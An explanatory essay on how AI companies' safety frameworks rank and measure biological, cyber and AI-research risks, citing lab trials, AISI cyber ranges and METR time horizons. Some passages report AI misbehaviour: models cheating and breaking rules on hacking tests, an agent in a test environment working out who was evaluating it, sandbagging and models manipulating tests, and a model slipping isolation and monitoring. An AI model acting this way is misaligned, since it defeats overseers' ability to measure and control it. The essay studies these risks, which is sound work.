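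The earlier panel also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to suppose that AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% a year in that case, but at 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

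### Could a cyberattack do as much damage?

NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017, is the standard example of a very costly cyberattack. It is usually estimated to have caused about $10 billion in damage, which is ten times the threshold in OpenAI's governance framework but a twentieth of the Preparedness Framework's $200 billion minimum. The estimate is rough, but the actual damage would have to be twenty times higher to reach that minimum. No cyberattack on record has killed thousands of people either.

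AI could increase the total damage from cyberattacks without making any single attack worse. OpenAI's High level covers models that automate existing kinds of attack and greatly increase their number. Twenty attacks on the scale of NotPetya would together cost $200 billion. The Preparedness Framework doesn't require the damage to come from a single event, so a surge of attacks could presumably count as severe harm.

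At the Critical level, OpenAI worries that one person or group could use a model to break into military or industrial systems. Such an attack might kill thousands of people, which would meet both of OpenAI's bars, but there is very little history from which to estimate its likelihood or death toll. Victims of ordinary cyberattacks can often limit the damage by restoring their data and fixing the flaw, whereas an epidemic keeps spreading without further effort from the attacker.

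Cyber ability could also weaken the protections against other dangers. OpenAI describes a model that can hack and carry out long plans without human direction. If it got around the isolation and monitoring that constrain it, OpenAI could lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk. This may be a better reason to take cyber threats seriously than the cost of past attacks.

### Research automation as a risk multiplier

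How much harm automated AI research could cause depends on the other dangers that Anthropic expects it to speed up. OpenAI fears that new abilities and risks, including risks to human control of the AI system itself, could emerge faster than its oversight can handle.

Suppose that at the current pace a model capable of helping to design a new pathogen is four years away, and that governments and companies need three years to prepare their defences. The defences will be ready a year before the model. If AI progress runs five times as fast, the pace in one of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level, the model will arrive in less than ten months and the world will be unprepared for more than two years. AI might speed up the defences too, but it can't necessarily make legislatures pass laws or companies build factories five times as fast.

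Automating research multiplies other AI risks, so it adds a lot to expected loss only if those risks are already large. If they cause 14,000 expected deaths a year and faster research doubles them, automation adds another 14,000. Someone who thinks the other risks are a tenth as large should expect it to add only 1,400. The exception is any danger that arises only with much more advanced AI, such as humans losing control of it, which could be far worse than anything in Righetti's calculation.

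Of the three dangers, this one may have the largest potential losses, but it also has the least evidence. Neither company's framework gives a probability or a number of deaths for it, and there is no past case to learn from. Faster research would also bring benefits sooner, including better medicines and defences, so the net effect on deaths is uncertain.

### Are the probabilities just guesses?

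To a large extent they are. One of the biggest unknowns in Righetti's calculation is how many people would try to start an epidemic. He estimated this using several methods, which gave bounds from 0.00002 to 100 attempts per million people per year. He considered some of the highest forecasts unreasonable and settled on about 0.03 for science and engineering graduates. Among the people Parry and colleagues first surveyed, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

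The disagreement extends to the worst outcomes. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median biorisk expert put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at 1% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.01%. With eight billion people alive, those figures imply 80 million and 800,000 expected deaths.

The medians for AI-enabled epidemics are closer to each other, but their sources overlap. Righetti asked six experts and five superforecasters to review his model. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year in the AI scenario, fairly close to his own, but they had read a draft of his reasoning first. Righetti also co-wrote the Forecasting Research Institute's study and used its survey data in his model.

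A defender of the severity argument can reply that ignoring a danger also involves a guess, namely that its probability is close to zero. For an epidemic with 2.5 million deaths, even an extra 0.01 percentage points of annual risk means 250 more expected deaths a year. This reply is reasonable, but a danger's size can't be the only reason to take it seriously, because a large enough imagined disaster will outweigh any real one. We also need some reason to think the disaster could happen. Natural epidemics provide part of that reason for biology, since they show that a virus can kill millions of people, but runaway AI research has no equivalent precedent.

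### Might ordinary harms add up to more?

Righetti describes the risk of epidemic terrorism without further help from AI as "much below other public health priorities". A mass-market product could do as much harm as even the AI scenario, which adds 12,000 deaths a year. A chatbot with a billion users would do so if it contributed to the death of about one user in 83,000 each year, though no single one of those deaths would be called a catastrophe.

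OpenAI says that its other safety work covers many harms below the bar, and that it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. This explains how OpenAI divides up its work, but it doesn't show that the severe risks are larger in total. The stronger reply is that when harms are frequent, a company can learn from the first cases and correct its product, but it can't do much about a pandemic after the first case. That reply assumes that the company notices the smaller harms and can tell that its product contributed to them.

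OpenAI's treatment of cyber risk makes this objection harder to dismiss. If many moderate cyberattacks can add up to severe harm, so can many moderate harms of other kinds. To exclude those, OpenAI would have to rely on another of its criteria, such as the requirement that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy.

### Does AI really make biological attacks more likely?

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argue that popular concern has gone well beyond the evidence. They reviewed public research on two ways AI could contribute to a biological attack: chatbots that help with finding information and planning, and specialised tools that help design toxins or pathogens. The studies that compared chatbots with ordinary internet access had not shown a statistically significant benefit. The specialised tools had serious limitations even in legitimate drug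 research.

Peppin and colleagues' more fundamental objection is that getting information is only an early step in an attack. The attacker also needs materials, equipment, laboratory skill and a way to release the agent. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that connected better information from a chatbot to success at these later stages. They didn't rule out a danger from future models, but they wanted researchers to analyse the whole chain of events.

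Righetti's calculation is an attempt to do that, although many of its inputs are still judgements. It also shows why the difficulty of an attack supports both sides. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials, while Righetti's later range is 23,000 to 405,000. Because this group is so small, an attack is unlikely today, but a model that can teach the missing skills could increase the number of potential attackers many times over.

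Much of the disagreement concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments exaggerate this barrier. It describes a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and documents conversations in which three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus. It concludes that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons.

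Accurate instructions don't guarantee a successful experiment, though, and the mid-2025 laboratory trial is better evidence of whether people succeed in practice. Its result counts against Brent and McKelvey's conclusion, at least for novices, but doesn't settle the matter for people with more training or for newer models. The studies that Peppin and colleagues reviewed are even older and used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. Peppin and colleagues' criticism is still a good reason to distrust precise estimates of the probability of an attack, but it doesn't change how large an epidemic could be.

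### Which danger has the best case?

Of the three threats, biology has the strongest claim to be among the gravest harms AI could cause. An engineered epidemic on the scale of COVID-19 would pass every severity threshold in the companies' documents, and history shows that epidemics can grow that large. The case is weaker on how much AI raises the probability of such an epidemic, though forecasters have produced estimates that others can criticise and revise. Research automation could turn out to be worse, but the case for ranking it above biology rests mainly on expectations about AI systems that don't exist yet. Cyber has the weakest case on severity, at least at OpenAI's High level, because it may take many attacks to reach a threshold that one epidemic could exceed many times over.

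Severity can't fully explain these lists, however. A nuclear weapon could also kill far more than thousands of people, yet OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear risks in 2025.

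## Can these dangers be measured better than others?

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can build or adopt tests that closely reflect the potential for severe harm. No company can let a model cause a harm such as an epidemic in order to test it, so every test measures a proxy that stands in for the harm. OpenAI says its automated tests measure proxies for its thresholds, and it checks their results with slower studies.

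Getting from a test score to a conclusion about harm takes several inferences. The score has to reflect an ability that the model also has outside the test. That ability has to give someone uplift, or let the model do the harmful work itself. And this extra help has to make severe harm more likely. The chain looks different for each danger:

| | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research |
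|---|---|---|---|
| Typical score | Correct answers to virology questions | Break-ins to simulated networks | Length of the software tasks a model can finish |
| Ability | Solving problems in laboratory work | Attacking real networks | Doing research that improves AI models |
| Uplift | More novices succeed in the laboratory | More or better attacks than hackers manage alone | Faster AI progress |
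| Harm | An epidemic | Severe damage to critical systems | Other dangers arrive before the defences do |

A company can be fairly sure of each of the three inferences and still be unsure of the conclusion. If each had an independent 80% chance of being right, all three would be right only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

### Biology: from the exam to the laboratory

Most biology tests are written exams. One of the best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recount in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the best model in the original study outscored 94% of expert virologists, even in their own specialties. In December 2025,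 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also reported that some models beat PhD-level researchers on tests of biological and chemical knowledge, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

These exams are good evidence that models know a lot about laboratory work, but much weaker evidence that anyone could use a model to make a weapon. The virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats it as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge" rather than of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. The report used only 107 of the test's 279 questions because the other 172 need images. Two developers' scores on the virology test may therefore be based on different sets of questions.

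Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use the knowledge in AI models. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them problems to solve on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Novices using the models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices weren't getting the full benefit of the models.

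*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied the question in a real laboratory. This trial led some forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey to lower their estimates. Righetti was one of its senior authors, and the Frontier Model Forum helped fund it.

The trial had 153 participants, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. A random draw gave 77 participants access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Both groups worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials.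 The people judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Hong and colleagues treated three of the tasks as the core of the process: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but chance could plausibly explain that difference. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. It was the only significant difference among the success rates that Hong and colleagues compared, which makes it weaker evidence, although the AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

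The lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, at the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. When they pooled the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably helped novices a little, but probably by much less than the factor of five that Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine.

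Both studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so differences between the models can't explain much of the gap between a fourfold improvement on a screen and a 1.4-fold improvement in the laboratory. Experts write the exam questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask, or notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Some of the skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues add that their participants may not have got the most out of the models. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work to a model.

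For biology, the step from knowledge to practical uplift is clearly the weakest of those that researchers can test. The trial even made that step easier than it would be for an attacker, since participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into a single project. Nobody can run an experiment on the final step, from uplift to an epidemic, so companies have to rely on forecasts like those that differed 200-fold.

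Laboratory evidence also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while the trial was still running, and the results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared since. Newer models may well have fewer of the faults that held these novices back, which is one reason companies sometimes add safeguards when a test can't rule out a danger.

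### Cyber: a test that resembles the harm

In a hacking test, the model actually tries to break into something. The simplest tests require the model to find a string of text, called a flag, hidden behind a security flaw. No model could solve AISI's expert-level tests of this kind before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

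A real attack requires many such steps in sequence, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that models try to attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the steps form nine milestones, which earn a model partial credit, and that a single run can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

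The next table combines the April results with those in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), from December.

| Range | Model | Published in 2026 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
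| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial equipment) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | December | Every completed run |

Ten attempts are too few to detect small differences. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported an earlier AISI result in which GPT-5.5 succeeded twice rather than three times, a difference that means very little. The change over the whole year is far too large to be this kind of noise.

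The usual criticism of these ranges is that nobody defends them against the attacking model, and AISI acknowledges this. In July 2026 it noted that its ranges still had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. In April it had concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

Zero Energy addresses part of this criticism. The institute built the range with stronger security and did not plant a route for the model to find. The two Astra models found their own routes. GPT-6.2 Astra's took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168. But the network still had no security team to respond, and one important protection was switched off for technical reasons. Help Net Security reports that a mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than the institute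 had intended.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The lack of defenders is therefore a good reason to doubt that the models could break into a well-run bank, but it casts little doubt on whether they could break into an average company.

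Tests on real products support the same conclusion. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, testers had the model look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but on none of the "Elite" ones. Because it did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

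The first inference is therefore stronger for cyber than for biology. Uplift is harder to judge because AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, though this matters less when a model can carry out the whole attack alone. The last inference is the weakest, because control of one company's network falls far short of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a cyber range doesn't measure how many companies an attacker could hit before defenders caught up.

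Real cyberattacks provide some evidence on that step, because they happen every day and investigators can study them afterwards. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that these abilities work outside a simulation, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Biosecurity researchers have no such supply of cases to study.

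### Autonomy: how long a task can a model finish?

The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon. METR gives models a large set of software tasks and records how long skilled people take to complete the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. It rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

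METR gets this number by fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that shows how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. It can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the result is one half.

The slope is very gentle for current models. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes but its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply that b is about 0.58, so the model should still succeed about 40% of the time on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon. The estimated horizon is also very sensitive to the success rate, doubling if the rate at a given task length rises from 45% to 55%.

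This sensitivity made the measure unreliable above 16 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, so the result on one task changes the success rate for that group by 20 percentage points. METR estimated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 5 to 66 hours. METR could still have recognised a much more capable model, but it stopped giving precise figures above 16 hours.

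Longer tasks would fix the statistics, but the tasks would still be too tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin complains that a computer can mark every task, that no task involves working with or against anyone else, and that mistakes rarely have consequences for the model. METR has been open about these limits. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a small and unrepresentative group, and concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will transform the economy or threaten people.

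That conclusion goes too far, at least for the trend. On AISI's own hacking tasks, the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's software tasks gave a doubling time of 4.2 months. But both sets consist of self-contained problems with clear answers, so their agreement can't show that progress is as fast in messier work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it isn't. He compares the forecasts with data OpenAI and Google released about their staff's use of AI, and finds that models handle much shorter tasks there. At 80% reliability, the task length inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend.

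For autonomy, even the first inference is doubtful. A long time horizon shows that a model can stay on a software task for hours. That ability is useful for research, self-replication and long cyberattacks, but it doesn't show that the model can do any of them. None of the three companies sets a threshold in hours.

### AI research: companies measuring themselves

Companies can avoid artificial tasks by measuring their own research, and Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on such measurements. The most detailed attempt so far is an investigation by METR, which Anthropic gave unusually deep access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a November 2026 post by the blogger thezvi, summarises the investigation. METR estimated that AI capabilities had recently been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution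 to research probably caused most of the increase.

Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress is also twice the normal rate. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. But METR's interval ran from 1.3 to 3 times the normal rate, so the evidence is compatible with either a modest speedup or a much larger one. Anthropic also redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions, and outsiders can't check those findings.

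The estimate depends on which models one counts. METR tracked progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines scores from many tests. According to thezvi, someone who looks only at public models can argue that Mythos was a single jump, with no lasting change of pace. An earlier Anthropic estimate of about 1.7 times rose to about 1.9 once newer internal models were included. A company that keeps its best models private therefore has information that greatly affects the estimate.

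For research automation, the hardest step is inferring how much models speed up research from what they can do. Even a precise figure for the pace of progress wouldn't show whether automation caused it, since the cause might be more staff or computing power. Anthropic also warns that making researchers twice as productive doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. A researcher who writes code in half the time may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

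OpenAI has two tests for the Critical level. It calls a fivefold pace of progress a "lagging" indicator and a superhuman research agent a "leading" one, because the agent would appear before the speedup. If the faster pace had to last three months to count, OpenAI would have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate by the time it could confirm the result.

METR has also tried a controlled experiment. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI model and human researchers achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% gain took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work.

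Six AI models then tried to improve on one of the recent records, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

These small gains are hard to reconcile with a doubling of progress at Anthropic, but they don't rule it out. The contest started from a program that people had already optimised heavily, and it used older models than Anthropic's latest internal ones. Research at a large company also includes much routine coding and testing, where AI may save far more time than it does on a problem that experts have already worked on for two years. Although the contest compares humans and AI more clearly, Anthropic's own data are more relevant to the more important question of how much AI speeds up research inside such a company.

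### When models outgrow the tests

A test is saturated when models score so well on it that their scores no longer show which is more capable. The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and the Astra models solved it the first time the institute used it, The Jakarta Post reports. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it will more than double in the five months it takes to build such a range.

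AISI has kept its older hacking tasks useful by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows in its cyber ranges. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit lets AISI compare models from different years, but it understates what an attacker using more tokens could do, so the results can be a poor guide to how dangerous the newest model is.

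A model that fails an easy virology exam is very unlikely to be much use to a bioterrorist, so a company can clear it without an expensive study. Once every new model passes, the exam is saturated, and the company can no longer use it to clear any of them. It must then either pay for the study or assume that the model may be dangerous. This happened in biology when models overtook the experts, and it is happening in cyber now.

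### When models recognise a test

Test scores also become less trustworthy if a model can tell that it is being tested. In one experiment, AISI placed an AI agent in the kind of closed environment it uses for evaluations. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its own operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

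The agent had identified its environment, which isn't the same as deliberately performing badly. But to hide an ability, a model would first need to recognise when to hide it. OpenAI plans to respond to this kind of sandbagging by finding ways to draw out the model's full ability or, failing that, by assuming a conservative upper limit on what it could do. Anthropic says it can't guarantee that its assessments of misaligned models will remain adequate, because models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

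Models can also score too well by cheating, and their scores then no longer reflect the skill that the testers meant to measure. AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating in its hacking tasks, and all five sometimes used shortcuts or broke explicit rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The cheating may still reveal something worrying, since it shows that a model has some ability to get around rules.

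A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested distorts tests of propensity more than tests of capability. A model can't solve Zero Energy just by recognizing that it is a test, but it can easily behave well for as long as it detects signs that it is being watched. This particularly affects Anthropic's category of misaligned models, which depends partly on what a model tends to do. Measuring a company's real research avoids some of the difficulty because the models are doing actual work.

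### Do companies look where measurement is easy?

If companies simply chose the dangers that are easiest to test, their lists would look very different. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, sorted 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies that the European Union's code of practice tells developers to consider:

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
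| Tendency to make things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber ability | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ability | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| AI research and development | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |

Cyber, weapons and autonomy together account for 53 questions, or about one in 3,700. Companies had tens of thousands of ready-made questions on false statements and bias, so they would have tracked those problems if they had wanted convenient tests. They had to commission or build most of their tests for biology, cyber and autonomy.

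The exact counts may be off because an AI model sorted the questions, although it agreed well with human experts on a sample. It often counted a factual question as a test of whether models make things up, because a wrong answer would be false. Prandi and colleagues also left out coding benchmarks, and their six general ones don't include specialist tests such as the virology exam or AISI's ranges. So the study shows that general benchmarks are nearly useless for measuring these dangers, but it can't show that nobody tests for them.

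Self-replication also fits the objection poorly. AISI has published RepliBench, a benchmark for early signs of this ability, but none of the three companies has a threshold for it. Similarly, OpenAI dropped persuasion even though researchers have run large experiments on it.

Slower social harms are partly measurable too. AISI has studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how the wording of a question affects sycophancy (a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear) and how much AI helps people at work. These are ordinary experiments, often easier to run than eight weeks of laboratory work. It is harder to work out from single conversations how society will change. To learn whether years of flattering answers make people worse at judging evidence, researchers would have to follow many users for years and compare them with similar people who didn't use AI, who may soon be hard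 to find.

Biology also has an unmeasured final step, but a laboratory can test the earlier steps within months. The intermediate steps of a slow harm take years and involve whole populations, so a company can't study them before releasing a model, which is when its framework requires an answer. After release, it could learn a good deal from records of how millions of people use its products. Some social harms look unmeasurable mainly because the frameworks rely so heavily on tests before release.

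The objection is more convincing when applied to how companies test for each danger. Anthropic tests automated research only in AI, the easiest field to assess. Biology testers use far more exams than laboratory trials, and METR uses tasks that a computer can mark. In each case the convenient test covers the part of the danger that takes place on a computer, where models are strongest. Hong and colleagues' trial shows how misleading that can be, since models barely helped novices in the laboratory, while the same generation of models made novices four times as accurate in tests on a computer.

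## Why do fixed thresholds suit some dangers and not others?

After measuring a danger, a company has to decide which result should change its plans. Companies set this out in their frameworks as if-then commitments. They can write workable commitments mainly for biology, though one argument for concentrating on biology, cyber and AI research is that such commitments are workable for all three.

In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR in 2023, gives an example of such a commitment. Suppose a model can advise someone who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If the model would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the company may release it only in a form from which a determined user would reliably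 fail to get the advice. The company must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A company that can't do this shouldn't release the model or even keep it, which probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

A commitment to act at a fixed threshold needs a trigger that testers can recognise, a believable link from the trigger to a severe harm, and a safeguard that would break the link. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, adds that the safeguard should be difficult to put in place, because a company that can remove a risk quickly and cheaply should do so as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible. Thresholds are for safeguards that cost too much to adopt early and take too long to build at the last minute, such as security good enough to keep out foreign spies. He also looks for risks with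 a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion, even after society has reacted to the first incidents.

Karnofsky concedes in his primer that if-then commitments fit badly where harm builds up through many small incidents. Companies may find such harms too hard to prepare for in advance, and may do better to watch for trouble and react. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse, which is relevant to his defense of the companies' approach.

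### Why biology fits well

A company can rank potential makers of biological weapons by their training and resources, from novices near the bottom to state weapons programmes near the top. Karnofsky proposes one threshold for novices and another for state programmes. A model would cross the second if it could raise several moderately resourced state programmes to at least the level of a well-funded team of top experts in 2023.

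The ranking is useful because each threshold specifies the kind of attacker its safeguards have to stop. A novice might try a jailbreak found online but is unlikely to break into a company's servers. Anthropic therefore recommends protection against jailbreaks and opportunistic theft for its lower biological threshold. For novel weapons, it recommends defences strong enough to stop well-funded and well-staffed attackers, roughly the fourth level on a security scale from RAND, a research organisation.

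Testers can also recruit people who resemble the attacker. Karnofsky suggests pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For the novice, the model would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. He cites the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists with new PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. A model that passed a limit eval might still be of little use to a real attacker, but nobody would have a practical way to find out, so Karnofsky would assume a strong possibility of danger.

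Even in biology, the thresholds are worded vaguely. Karnofsky complained in 2024 about phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", from which a tester can't tell how much help is too much. Anthropic's current threshold still refers to models that "significantly help" people, and OpenAI's to "meaningful" assistance.

### How much help is too much?

A threshold can be based on the amount of risk that society will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that companies have defined unacceptable systems by what the models can do, and do not seem to use limits on the risk itself. A company could use such a limit directly, by estimating a model's risk and comparing it with the limit, or indirectly, for instance to help choose a capability threshold.

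The indirect method needs a simple formula:

extra expected deaths a year = attempts a year × rise in the chance of success × deaths per success

In an invented example, ten groups a year try to carry out a biological attack, a model raises each group's chance of success by 0.5 percentage points, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The model then adds 10 × 0.005 × 10,000 = 500 expected deaths a year.

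If society will tolerate only 50, the largest acceptable rise is 50 / (10 × 10,000) = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Attempts a year | Deaths per success | Largest acceptable rise, for 50 extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.05 percentage points |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.005 percentage points |
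| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.0005 percentage points |

No practical trial could detect a rise of 0.05 percentage points in the success rate. If 1% of people succeeded without AI, researchers would need about 640,000 participants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 1.05%. The 2025 laboratory trial had 153 participants in total.

A trial in which everyone failed wouldn't show that the risk is within the tolerance either. If none of 77 people with AI succeeded, their true success rate could still be as high as 3.8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Assuming nobody could succeed without AI, that rate would mean 3,800 extra deaths a year in the example, 76 times the tolerance.

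Researchers can make the problem easier by testing one stage of the attack. Suppose only one in a hundred people who finish the laboratory work would carry out a successful attack, because the rest would fail to release the agent or the police would catch them. A rise of five percentage points in laboratory success would then add only 0.05 points to the chance of a successful attack. If 5% of people finished the laboratory work without AI, a trial with about 430 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 10%. But the threshold depends on the one-in-a-hundred figure, which the trial can't check. If the true figure is one in ten, the largest acceptable rise in laboratory success falls from five points to half a point.

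The formula also assumes that AI doesn't change the number of attempts, but more people may try if a model makes success more likely. Somebody also has to choose the tolerance, which can't come from OpenAI's definition of severe harm because it includes no probability. Karnofsky says the public should have a say in which potential catastrophes justify costly safeguards, since the choice involves value judgements.

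Describing a threshold by a type of attacker and a task avoids the false precision of a figure like 0.05 points. But it also means a company can't show from tests alone that a model below the threshold keeps the risk within any particular limit.

### Cyber: where would the line go?

Hacking ability has no obvious step like the one from "cannot make a biological virus" to "can make a biological virus". Many people can already break into computer networks, and models have been completing longer and longer parts of an attack. Because this ability increases fairly smoothly, a company has to choose where along the way to set its threshold.

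Karnofsky considered two possible cyber thresholds: a model that gives a moderately resourced state programme the technical hacking ability of a top intelligence service, and a model that dramatically speeds up the discovery of valuable security flaws. He thought both might justify heavy investment in safeguards, but that the case for very high damage was probably weaker than for some of the other dangers he discussed.

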